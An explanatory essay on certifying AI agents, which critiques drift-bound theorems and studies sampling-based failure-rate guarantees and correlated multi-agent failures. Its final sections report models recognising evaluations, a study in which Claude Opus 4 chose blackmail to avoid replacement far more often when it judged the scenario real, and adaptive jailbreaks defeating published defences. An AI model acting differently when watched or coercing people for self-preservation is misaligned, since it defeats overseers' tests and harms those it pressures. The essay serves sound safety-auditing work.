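Suppose a motor has to hold a cart at a mark on a rail. The cart has mass m, its distance from the mark is x and its velocity is v. The controller measures x and v and applies the force −kx − cv. The first part pushes the cart back towards the mark, and the second brakes it. By Newton's second law,

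m dv/dt = −kx − cv

An engineer can now follow the quantity

V = ½mv² + ½kx²

which is zero only when the cart rests at the mark. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = v(−kx − cv) + kxv = −cv²

This is never positive, so V never exceeds its starting value V₀. Since ½kx² is part of V, the cart is never more than √(2V₀/k) from the mark. With a mass of 2 kg and k = 50 newtons per metre, a knock that sets the cart moving at 0.5 metres per second gives V₀ = 0.25 joules. The cart then strays at most 10 cm, however long it runs. It also returns to the mark, because V falls whenever the cart moves and the cart can stay at rest only at the mark, where the force is zero.

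The engineer never had to solve the equation of motion, and the argument works for any positive mass and braking strength. But the equation has to be right. For the cart, its form comes from Newton's law, the engineer can weigh the cart to find m, and the engineer programmed k and c. The engineer can test the remaining assumptions, such as that the motor is strong enough and the sensor has no delay.

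The method also requires a complete description of the state. For the cart, this means position and velocity, which together determine how it will move next. Position alone is not enough, because a cart at the mark may be standing still or moving quickly.

Bhardwaj notes that contracts for physical machines usually concern continuous states that obey physical laws, with well-understood noise. Language-model agents lack both advantages. An agent's state includes its conversation, its past tool calls and their meaning, and its randomness comes from choosing tokens.

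### The drift theorem for agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, February 2026) applies Lyapunov's method to agents. A contract is a file of rules that a monitoring program checks at every turn. Hard rules, such as never revealing personal data, allow no exceptions. An agent may break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it complies again within a set number of turns. When an agent breaks a soft rule, the monitor can send the model a corrective prompt and ask for a new answer, a step called recovery.

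Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the default weights for the two parts of the drift score:

D = 0.6 × (weighted share of rules broken) + 0.4 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence from reference actions)

An agent that breaks a tenth of its rules and has a divergence of 0.05 gets a score of 0.08.

The theorem assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

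Here α is the rate at which the agent would drift from the contract without correction. γD is the rate of recovery, which grows in proportion to the drift D. The last term adds random shocks of strength σ, where W is the standard mathematical model of continuous random motion.

The two steady forces balance at D = α/γ. Let e = D − α/γ be the distance from that level, and take V = e² as the Lyapunov function. Its expected value changes at the rate

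−2γ E[V] + σ²

The first term comes from the pull back. The second arises because random shocks increase the squared distance on average, even though they are equally likely to go either way: if e moves to e + s or e − s with equal chance, the average of e² rises by s². The terms cancel when E[V] = σ²/(2γ). In the long run, D therefore has

mean = α/γ

variance = σ²/(2γ)

and since its long-run distribution is normal,

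P(D > α/γ + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²)

for any margin η above the mean. The expected squared distance approaches its long-run value exponentially, at rate 2γ.

### What the equation assumes

These results are correct for the equation, which physicists have studied since 1930 as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. But the proof does not use any property of an agent. The equation already includes the pull back towards α/γ, so the theorem cannot be evidence that such a pull exists. For the cart, the engineer programmed the restoring force. Bhardwaj says the designer controls γ through how often checks run and how strong the recovery is, but does not derive its value from any particular corrective prompt. By default, the software only reports broken soft rules, and whoever deploys it has to supply the corrections.

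The paper's main condition for bounded drift is γ > α. In its equation, however, any positive γ gives a finite mean score, equal to α/γ. The condition only keeps that mean below 1, which the score can't exceed anyway. An agent with α = 0.18 and γ = 0.2 meets the condition with a mean score of 0.9. Even if an agent's actions have nothing in common with the reference, it has to break at least five sixths of its rules by weight to score that high. An auditor needs a limit on α/γ that is small enough to matter for the application.

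The equation also makes an agent's expected future depend only on its present score, so two agents with a score of 0.1 have the same expected future, whatever their conversations and memories contain. But an agent could store lessons that make it less safe later, like those Zhao and colleagues studied, while its score stays low. *Your Agent May Misevolve* also reports sudden declines after particular experiences, which fit the equation badly because its random shocks are small and continuous.

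The theorem defines D as the divergence between actions alone, but the experiments report the combined score, which includes rule-breaking. A normal distribution can also produce scores below 0 or above 1. Bhardwaj acknowledges that ignoring the lower limit is a simplification and argues that it rarely matters when the noise is small.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer estimates α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.03, with time measured in turns. The long-run mean is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If the auditor's limit is 0.25, the margin η is 0.15 and the bound on exceeding the limit is

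exp(−0.2 × 0.15²/0.03²) = exp(−5) ≈ 0.7%

The exact probability under the equation is lower still, about 0.08%.

If recovery is only half as strong as the developer believed, so that γ is 0.1, the mean doubles to 0.2 and the standard deviation rises from 0.047 to 0.067. The limit is then less than one standard deviation above the mean. Under the model, the probability of exceeding it is about 23%, nearly 300 times the probability at the developer's value of γ.

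A short test could easily miss this. An agent with γ = 0.1 that starts with a score of zero has only about a 4% chance of scoring above 0.25 at turn 12, because its score has not yet climbed to its long-run level.

Even with the right parameters, the probability applies to a single moment, not to the whole deployment. With γ = 0.2, the score would be above 0.25 in about 8 of every 10,000 turns. Those turns would tend to cluster, since a high score takes several turns to fall. The equation implies that the score will pass any fixed limit if the deployment runs long enough.

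Bhardwaj also turns the tail bound into a design rule that gives the γ needed for a chosen limit and probability. For a 99.9% chance of staying below 0.25 in this example, the exact formula requires γ of about 0.23. The paper's simplified version requires 0.30, which is stricter than necessary here. But the simplification is mathematically wrong, and with α = 0.2 it gives 1.02, which is below the 1.14 the exact formula requires, so an auditor should use the exact formula.

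A second result in the paper concerns how long an agent can go without an uncorrected violation. If an agent complies at each turn with probability q, independently of other turns, it complies for T turns with probability qᵀ. If recovery corrects each violation with probability r, the chance that no violation remains uncorrected is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.99, the agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 turns without a violation. With r = 0.95, it has at least a 95% chance of correcting every violation in those 100 turns. This lower bound falls to zero at 2,000 turns, where the exact probability under the same assumptions is 37%. The assumption that turns are independent is doubtful here because drift means earlier turns affect later ones.

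### The 12-turn test

Bhardwaj tested the drift theorem on four models that gave financial advice in 12-turn conversations. Each model had 30 sessions with a contract and 30 without. In the sessions with a contract, the prompt included the rules, and the monitor could request one corrected answer per turn. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer met the 12 rules. Bhardwaj announces figures on how well these judgments agree with a human expert's but does not include them in the paper.

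| Model | Mean score | Highest score | Fitted long-run mean | Fitted γ | R² of the fit | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 17% |

R² is the share of variation in the scores that the fitted curve accounts for. Bhardwaj interprets these results as confirming the theorem. In Bhardwaj's view, drift was stable at first, then rose gradually but stayed below the alert threshold, and the fitted curves capture this general pattern despite differences between models.

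The shape of the curve counts against the equation, which predicts that a score starting below its long-run mean rises fastest at the beginning and then levels off. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12. Since its average over the session was 0.109, the last four turns must have averaged about 0.16, so most of the rise came almost at once. A straight line would fit these values about as well as the equation did.

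The fitted values are also hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that contracts bound drift to a long-run level below 0.27. For three of the four models, the fitted long-run mean is higher than any observed score, and for two of them it is 0.50. The 0.27 figure matches the highest score within 12 turns, not the level at which drift would settle according to the equation. With γ = 0.02, GPT-5.2 would need about 35 turns to cover half the distance to its long-run mean, so 12 turns are too few to tell whether its score will level off.

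The fitted γ does not appear to measure the strength of recovery. Mistral Large 3 had the highest fitted γ but the lowest rate of successful recovery, while GPT-5.2 recovered every time with a fitted γ a tenth as large.

A comparison with an earlier six-turn experiment suggests that drift was still growing in these sessions, although Bhardwaj describes the rate of soft violations as roughly constant. GPT-5.2 broke soft rules 6.1 times in six turns and 15.7 times in twelve. If the first six turns of the longer sessions matched the earlier experiment, its rate rose by about 60% in the last six. By the same calculation, the rate rose by more than 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, and fell slightly for Llama.

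### Missing comparisons

The sessions without a contract could have shown how much recovery reduces drift. Bhardwaj predicted that drift would keep growing in these sessions and that the gap between them and the sessions with a contract would widen. But the paper gives no drift score for the sessions without a contract, on the grounds that there is nothing to measure their drift against, so neither prediction was tested.

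The paper counts soft violations in the uncontracted sessions by running their transcripts through the same checks afterwards. It reports fewer than one per session, compared with 10 to 19 in the contracted sessions. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that were already there, as a test suite reveals existing bugs. If they were already there, the same checks should have found them in the uncontracted transcripts too. In the August paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the uncontracted baseline detects almost no soft violations "by construction", so the contrast measures the value of monitoring. The contrast does not show whether a contract makes an agent behave better.

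A further experiment removed parts of the contract one at a time, in sessions of six turns. Under the theorem, removing recovery should raise the mean score sharply, but each model's mean score stayed exactly the same. For example, it stayed at 0.084 for GPT-5.2 and 0.153 for Mistral Large 3.

The timing of the measurement may explain the unchanged scores. According to the paper's description of the software, the monitor scores each answer before recovery. In that case, recovery could not improve the score of the turn it corrects, and that score would be little evidence of whether recovery works. Corrected answers should still make later turns somewhat better. But according to the description of the experiments, the corrected answer is the one that counts, which would make the unchanged scores harder to explain.

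The scores did not change in the other conditions either, including one with no rules, where the rule-breaking part should have been zero. Bhardwaj concludes that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. But the score includes rule-breaking by definition, and separate sessions with a language model rarely give identical averages, so the score seems not to have been recalculated for each condition.

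Bhardwaj also ran 720 sessions in which a hostile or contradictory message arrived at the third turn, a way to test whether the agents recover from a disturbance. The agents complied with 91 to 100% of the hard rules afterwards, and after direct attempts to override the contract, all four models broke fewer soft rules than before. The results do not include how the drift score changed after the message, so they do not show whether it returned at the predicted rate.

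In August, Bhardwaj and colleagues restated the theorem but wrote that its drift dynamics are "carried, not tested". They did not estimate α, γ or σ in any of their new experiments, and they call γ > α a theoretical statement in that paper. They also say that their work does not show how quickly a certificate loses its value as a deployment drifts from the conditions under which it was issued.

Other measurements of agents with fixed weights do not fill this gap. Zhao and colleagues did not measure a force that would bring agents back towards safe behaviour, and Rath's figures come from simulations.

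### Models that keep training

In some systems the weights also move during use, because the model continues to train on new data. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, treats the weights as a point that moves under training and random noise. The Lyapunov function is

V = ½ × (distance from the present weights to the nearest validated weights)²

Suppose that at every moment the expected rate of change of V is at most −λ(V − V∞), for some positive rate λ and floor V∞. Then

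E[V(t)] ≤ V∞ + (V(0) − V∞)e^(−λt)

so on average the weights return to a neighbourhood of the validated set. They do not return to the set itself, because noise keeps disturbing them. In Nagaraj's simplest example, each of d weights returns to its approved value at rate a while noise of strength σ disturbs it, and the floor is dσ²/(4a).

The floor grows with the number of weights. With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.001, a typical weight strays by about 0.002. Across the million weights of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this adds up to a distance of about 2.2. The spectral norm of the change, which the layer-by-layer bound uses, would be about 0.14 if the deviations are independent. In a network of 30 such layers, each with norm 1, that bound would allow the output to change by about 50, although the approved output had a length of at most 1. Stable weights therefore do not guarantee stable behaviour. Nagaraj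 also considers distance between weights a poor primary measure, because a small move in a sensitive direction can change behaviour more than a large move elsewhere.

Nagaraj also states that V almost surely ends up at or below the floor, V∞. This is false for the paper's own example, where V∞ is the long-run average of V, so V keeps rising above it. With a single weight, V is above the floor about 32% of the time. An auditor can therefore rely only on the bound for the average of V.

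The condition also requires training to pull the weights back towards the validated set. Ordinary training lowers the loss on new data, whether or not that moves the weights closer to the set. A developer could add the pull by penalising distance from the approved weights, or could reject any update that takes the weights beyond a set distance from them. This case is closer to the cart than Bhardwaj's is, because the developer writes the update rule. If the rule rejects every update beyond the limit, the auditor can bound the distance without any theory of random processes, but still has to show what that bound means for the system's behaviour.

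### Models that influence one another

Stability can also fail when several stable systems interact. Nagaraj's paper on coupled models, whose cryptographic proofs concerned a firm's declared values, uses the sum of the models' squared states as its Lyapunov function. Two models are enough to show the effect. Leaving out noise and measuring each model's state from its target, the equations are

dW₁/dt = −αW₁ − γW₂

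dW₂/dt = −αW₂ − γW₁

Here γ is the strength of the models' influence on each other, not the strength of recovery. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(W₁ − W₂)/dt = −(α − γ)(W₁ − W₂)

If γ is larger than α, the difference grows exponentially, and an auditor who approved each model separately would miss this growth. For example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.12, either model alone would halve its distance from the target in about 7 time units, but the difference between them would double every 35 units.

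For larger groups, the threshold is α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix that describes who influences whom. This formula gives the earlier thresholds for five models, 0.4 with equal influence and 0.1 with one central model. If the five form a ring, the threshold is 0.12. With one central model, the Lyapunov function can prove stability only up to 0.08. Between 0.08 and 0.10 the system is stable, but the sum of squares can rise temporarily before it falls. A failed Lyapunov proof therefore does not show that a system is unstable.

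The thresholds depend on a questionable sign in the equations, which makes a rise in one model's state push the other's down. Models that share training data might well move in the same direction instead. If the sign were reversed, the sum of the models' states would become unstable rather than their difference, and the threshold would be γ = α for every arrangement. Five models that all influence one another equally could then tolerate a coupling of only 0.10 instead of 0.40.

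The state in Nagaraj's equations is meant to be something smaller than the raw weights of a large model, such as the weights of an adapter or a summary statistic chosen at validation. The equations pull each state towards zero, and a model whose weights were all zero would be useless. Experiments could test whether such a quantity in a real system follows the equations, but Nagaraj's studies of coupled models are simulations, as are the studies of self-adapting models. Of the three Lyapunov results, only Bhardwaj's comes with data from real language models.

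### How to test a drift bound

A convincing test would first estimate the parameters, then check the predictions on long runs not used in the estimate. This requires a moderate amount of data. If γ is about 0.2 and the equation holds, the estimate from a single 12-turn session has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as γ itself. About 1,000 turns would reduce the error to 0.02.

The developer would then publish predictions before the held-out runs begin. With the worked example's parameters, the score should average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.047. If someone pushes it to 0.3, it should fall to 0.2 after about 3.5 turns on average and to 0.15 after about 7. Weakening recovery should raise the long-run mean in proportion, so halving γ should double it. If the mean does not move, the equation is wrong about what pulls the score back, even if the curve fits well.

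The held-out runs should last several hundred turns, so that scores have time to settle. Evaluators should score agents with and without recovery using the same checks, run by a fixed program where the rules allow it. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that such scoring is practical at scale by scoring 18,000 two-agent tasks without a model as judge, though they were studying a different question.

Bhardwaj lists studies over weeks or months of continuous deployment as future work. Such studies would also show whether the parameters stay constant. If customers begin asking about a new product and α doubles, the long-run mean also doubles, and a bound estimated from the old requests will be too low. The held-out runs therefore have to include new kinds of requests and the memories an agent collects over months of use.

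## Certifying failure rates by sampling

Stability theory requires an equation for how a system changes, and network verification requires the system's weights. An auditor who has neither can still run the deployed system many times and count the failures. The resulting limit on the failure rate applies to a system of any size, because its derivation treats the system as a *black box*, using only its inputs and outputs.

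### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails on a randomly chosen request with probability p. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

If p is 3/n or more, this chance is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. After n trials without a failure, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

Three thousand trials without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, and about three million support a limit of one in a million. Demonstrating the aviation standard that Levy and Perl cite, one failure in a billion hours, would take about three billion hours without a failure. Failures raise the limit to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two, where n is the number of trials, so a system that fails once needs about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 0.1%.

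The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If a developer tests twenty versions that each fail at exactly 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An auditor therefore has to know how many versions the developer tried.

The bound also assumes independent trials. A tester could write 100 request templates and fill each with 30 different names to get 3,000 trials. If failure depends only on the template, these amount to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

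Somebody also has to judge each result correctly. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials without a recorded failure support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. A judge who wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand will record about three failures in 3,000 trials of a perfect system, so a test that allows no failures would pass that system only 5% of the time. A limit of one in a million requires about three million answers, and reviewing them at one minute each would take 50,000 hours.

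Finally, the test cases have to come from the same distribution as the requests the deployed system receives. Otherwise the failure rate in deployment can exceed the tested rate by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, and more trials from the test distribution do not reduce this gap.

### Conformal risk control

If a system fails too often, its developer can withhold the answers it is least sure of. *Conformal risk control* is a method for choosing the cut-off. Suppose the system gives each answer a confidence score and releases only answers that score above a threshold. The developer has 999 past cases with known correct answers and wants at most 5% of future requests to receive a wrong answer. The procedure has three steps:

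1. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have released in the 999 cases.
2. Add one to each count, as if the next case will also go wrong.
3. Choose the lowest threshold whose total is at most 50, which is 5% of 1,000.

To see why this works, we can compare the developer with someone who already knows the next case and picks the lowest threshold that releases at most 50 wrong answers in all 1,000 cases. The developer's threshold is at least as high, because the developer assumed the worst about the next case. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the 50 or fewer released wrong answers is at most 5%.

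The method needs no assumption about the model, but the 5% is a share of all requests, including those that get no answer. If the system releases half of its answers, up to 10% of the released ones may be wrong. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which does not hold under drift. For example, cases from before and after a model update are not exchangeable.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

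An auditor who uses the 3/n bound has to choose the number of trials, n, before testing starts. If a team instead restarts the count after every failure, even a system that fails 0.2% of the time will eventually produce 3,000 clean trials in a row, after about 200,000 trials on average. The team would then wrongly certify that the system fails at most 0.1% of the time.

An *anytime-valid* test keeps the same limit on its error probability no matter how often someone checks the results. It works like a bet against the hypothesis that the system fails at least 0.1% of the time. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each trial, the tester chooses one factor to multiply the stake by if the system succeeds and another if it fails. The factors must not let the stake grow on average if the hypothesis is true. *Ville's inequality* then implies that, under the hypothesis, the stake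 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the tester can reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence.

The boldest bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.999 after a success and by zero after a failure. It reaches 20 after 2,995 clean trials. This matches the 3/n bound, and the tester can check the results at any time, but a single failure ends the test. A more cautious bet, tuned to a system that fails 0.02% of the time, multiplies the stake by 0.9998/0.999 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure. It reaches 20 after about 3,740 clean trials, plus about 2,010 more for each failure. A tester who does not know the likely failure rate can split the stake equally among ten bets tuned to different rates. The total will always be at least a tenth of what the best bet would have reached alone.

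Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their version of this test on 8,000 simulated streams of 500 tasks each. The system succeeded exactly 80% of the time, and the test was meant to certify only systems that do better than that. For the six bet sizes they tried, it wrongly certified at most 4.7% of the streams. They also report average times to certification of 15 to 404 tasks, depending on the bet, and treat this as a difference in speed. But those times come from the wrong certifications in the same simulation, so they don't measure how quickly the test certifies a system that qualifies. The bet with the shortest average time cuts the stake to a hundredth after each failure, so it would often never certify a system that succeeds 90% of the time.

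The test allows trials to depend on one another. It rejects the hypothesis that the chance of failure, given all earlier results, was too high at every trial. Passing therefore shows only that the system was good enough at some point. In one demonstration, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software issued a certificate after 14 tasks and kept it in force through 340 consecutive failures. The certificate remained mathematically correct because later failures do not undo the earlier evidence. To learn how the system behaves now, an auditor has to discard old evidence and test again.

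### Renewing a certificate from recent labels

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a method called Drift2Act that repeatedly certifies a model's recent error rate. It keeps a window of the latest 1,024 inputs for which labels (correct answers) could have arrived, and asks for labels for a random sample of them. If n labels give an error rate R̂, the upper limit is

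U = R̂ + √( ln(π²n²/(6δₜ)) / (2n) )

The error allowance δₜ shrinks at each step t so that the allowances sum to 5%. All the limits therefore hold together with 95% confidence, even if the controller decides how many labels to request after seeing earlier results. The proof requires a random sample from the window and a loss between 0 and 1, but no assumption about how the inputs drift.

If U is at most 20%, the model keeps running, and the controller may make lightweight corrections. If U is higher, the controller withholds predictions or passes cases to a person, then schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version. Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on streams of images in which labels arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the number of steps at which the error rate on the predictions the model did make exceeded 20%.

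| Image stream | Alarm only | Controller without certificate | Controller with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from several hospitals | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Objects in several drawing styles | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| Small photographs with artificial drift | 52 | 8 | 0 |

On the hospital images, the certificate cut recovery time from 98 to 62 steps but raised the total cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units. Retraining costs 12 units and each label costs 0.05.

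These results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. The largest label request is 64, which adds a margin of at least 0.31 to R̂. U would then exceed 20% even if every prediction were correct, and the controller would have to withhold predictions all the time. Yet on the hospital images, it intervened unnecessarily in only 10% of steps. The experiments may have combined labels from several requests, but by step 1,000 the formula requires about 370 labels in the current window, with every labeled prediction correct. The whole stated budget allows at most 492 labels for that stream. The low counts are therefore weak evidence for the certificate as described.

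The certificate also reacts late to sudden change because it covers the average error rate over the window. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 60%, that average would take about 330 further predictions to pass 20%, including the label delay. The formula suits only loose limits, because its margin does not shrink when errors are rare. To certify an error rate of at most 0.1%, it would need about 19 million labels without an error, compared with 3,000 for the 3/n bound.

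### Renewing permission to release answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies anytime-valid testing to language models that continue to train during use. In its example, a hospital's medical assistant learns from new cases every week. A contract allows at most 5% of the released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. The hospital cannot pool its data with others or wait for a quarterly average, so the limit has to hold for its own answers at all times.

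The system answers each question five times and takes the majority answer. Its confidence score depends on how many of the five agree. Khosravi and Huo then set 15 possible thresholds and run a separate bet for each one against the hypothesis that releasing answers at that threshold would exceed the limit. If an answer would pass the threshold, its check result changes the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 − λ(f − α))

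Here f is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted failure rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The system may use a threshold once the stake for that threshold is large enough, and it always uses the most permissive one that has qualified. If none has qualified, it releases no answers.

With a 5% error allowance δ, the stake has to reach 600, because the test splits half of δ across 15 thresholds and reserves the other half for another part of the proof. Khosravi and Huo's rule for choosing λ makes small bets when α is small, so a threshold then needs more clean answers to qualify. It needs at least 106 at α = 20% and about 2,300 at 5%, and it would need about 6.4 million at 0.1%. To avoid a long wait, Khosravi and Huo start the bets on calibration data from before release, so the first certificates depend partly on how well those data represent deployment.

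With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers. The proof covers all times simultaneously and does not require exchangeable cases. It assumes that less confident answers fail more often and that a threshold, once safe, remains safe, apart from a declared allowance for drift.

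The failure rate among released answers stayed within the limit in all 480 streams, which covered eight sets of questions and six limits, with ten streams for each combination. The table shows five of the sets.

| Questions | Limit | Failures if all answers are released | Share released | Failures among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 20% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
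| Clinical inference (MedNLI) | 20% | 21.0% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 5% | 5.0% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 10% | 10.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
| Legal cases (CaseHOLD) | 25% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

At these limits, conformal risk control released nothing on six of the eight sets.

Khosravi and Huo also ran five experiments in which the model trained between rounds, with 10,300 answers in total. At limits between 15 and 40%, there were no violations in 100 streams, and the system released at least half of its answers. But they lengthened the streams by repeating the recorded answers in shuffled order, which removes much of the drift over time. In the mathematics experiment, the most permissive safe threshold fell three times in eight rounds of training. Such falls break the assumption behind the basic version of the method, which never withdraws a threshold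 because it assumes that safe thresholds stay safe. Another version withdraws every threshold at set times and then takes 100 to 400 rounds to requalify them.

The hardest test used 160 streams across 16 settings, with the questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. Khosravi and Huo's method had no violations, while conformal risk control broke the limit in 36 streams. However, their method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings, although the abstract says it avoids both violations and total refusal in every setting. Releasing nothing satisfies the contract but would leave a hospital without an assistant.

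The two methods need different labels. Drift2Act needs correct answers for a random sample of recent inputs, though these may arrive late. Khosravi and Huo's method needs every answer to be checked, including those it withholds, because otherwise a more permissive threshold could never qualify. It can also work when only a random share of answers is checked, but checking 10% can make certification take ten times as long. Their proof assumes an automatic check with a definite result, and they leave judgments by another language model for later work.

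### Agents that fail together

An auditor might try to avoid running three million trials by having a second agent check the first. The two failure rates can be multiplied only if the agents fail independently. In that case, if each agent fails in 0.1% of cases, both fail in one case in a million.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 18,000 tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each task, one agent handed its work to a second, and a fixed program scored both. The first agent was always Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The second was another copy of Mistral Small, a different model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor. The researchers ran 6,000 tasks for each pairing.

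With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 (90.0%) of those. The first agent failed in 39.4% of all missions and the second in 37.2%. If they had failed independently, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%.

Whether multiplying the two agents' individual rates is dangerous depends on how the agents work together. If both have to succeed, multiplication predicts a success rate of 38%, below the measured 60%, so the error is on the safe side. If one success is enough, as with a backup or a checker, multiplication understates the risk of both failing by a factor of two and a half.

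The factor can be larger when failures are rare. In a smaller experiment with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, the first agent failed in 1.7% of 1,901 missions and the second in 5.9%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.1%, but both agents failed in 1.7% of missions, because the second failed every time the first did. Some of this may come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But copies of the same model also tended to fail together when they never saw each other's output.

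Using a different model made the agents' failures less dependent, but not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently.

| Second agent | Both failed, among missions where either did | Odds ratio |
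|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | about 780 |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | about 130 |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.5% | about 110 |

Changing the vendor as well as the model made no clear further difference, contrary to Bhardwaj and colleagues' preregistered prediction. The lower overlap for the same vendor is misleading because that second model was weaker and often failed alone. The study tested only one substitute of each kind, so it cannot show how much vendor diversity helps in general.

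### A floor without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the chance that all agents succeed, using only measured rates. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together in 46.5%. Among the missions where the first agent succeeds, the second also succeeds in 46.5% of all missions, and so does the third. Both groups have to fit within the first agent's 60%, so they overlap in at least

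46.5% + 46.5% − 60% = 33%

of missions. All three agents therefore succeed in at least 33% of missions, however their failures are related.

For more agents, a computer solves the same kind of problem by *linear programming*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear conditions. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. The program finds probabilities that match the measured rates, add up to 1 and make it as unlikely as possible that all four succeed. To allow for sampling error, it replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval and divides a 5% error allowance among the intervals.

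In an experiment with four copies of the same model and 717 missions, the success rates of single agents and pairs gave a certified floor of 24.55% on the rate at which all four succeed. Adding the success rates of groups of three raised the floor to 41.16%. All four actually succeeded in 53.3% of missions. Most of the gap comes from the small sample, since the same calculation with exact rates would give a floor of about 52.7%.

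An auditor who can observe all four agents on the same missions can count their joint successes directly, without the linear program. For these 717 missions, that count gives a 95% lower limit of about 50%. The program is useful when the auditor has data on smaller groups of agents but has never run the complete system.

Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures are related is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated agents that matched such a model in all single and paired success rates but not in how often all three succeeded. The model's supposed 95% lower limit was valid in 36% of simulations with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The linear program's floor was valid in every simulation.

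The floor still assumes that missions are independent. The measured dependence was slight, and allowing for more dependence than the largest value measured lowered the floors by at most 2.7 percentage points. The certificate also applies only to one distribution of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents, so upgrading a single model invalidates it. The number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the method is infeasible for a chain of fifty agents.

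### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same in a test as it would on the same task in use, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. If one test transcript and one real transcript were drawn at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

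Even 83% is enough to undermine a certificate. It implies a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the test and real transcripts, so the total variation bound cannot rule out a failure rate 42 percentage points higher in use than in testing. The model has enough information to behave differently in use, but this does not show that it would.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model's conclusion may not have caused the difference, since both could depend on how its reasoning happened to develop. But if a model always recognised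 the test and behaved accordingly, 1,000 trials would support an upper limit of about 8% on the blackmail rate, while the rate in real use could be 55%. More trials would make the estimate of the test rate more precise but would not correct this error. Newer models may differ in how often they recognise tests and in how much their behaviour changes when they do.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by replaying recorded requests from real users. This works better for single answers than for agents, whose tools and surroundings have to be simulated. Auditors can also sample from live use, as Drift2Act and Khosravi and Huo's method do. If auditors choose at random which answers to check after the model has produced them, the model cannot behave better only on the checked ones. But a failure found this way has already happened. A system that fails once in a million requests will cause about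 three failures while the auditor collects three million live cases, which is unacceptable if one failure would be catastrophic.

### Users who search for failures

A certified failure rate is an average over ordinary requests, but some users look for requests that make the system fail. Even without skill, they can succeed by trying many times. If a system fails on 0.1% of requests, a user who tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and 3,000 tries raise this to 95%.

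A skilled attacker learns from each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 published defences against attempts to make language models break their rules. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests may have measured the success rate of older attacks correctly, but those attacks did not represent what a determined user would try next.

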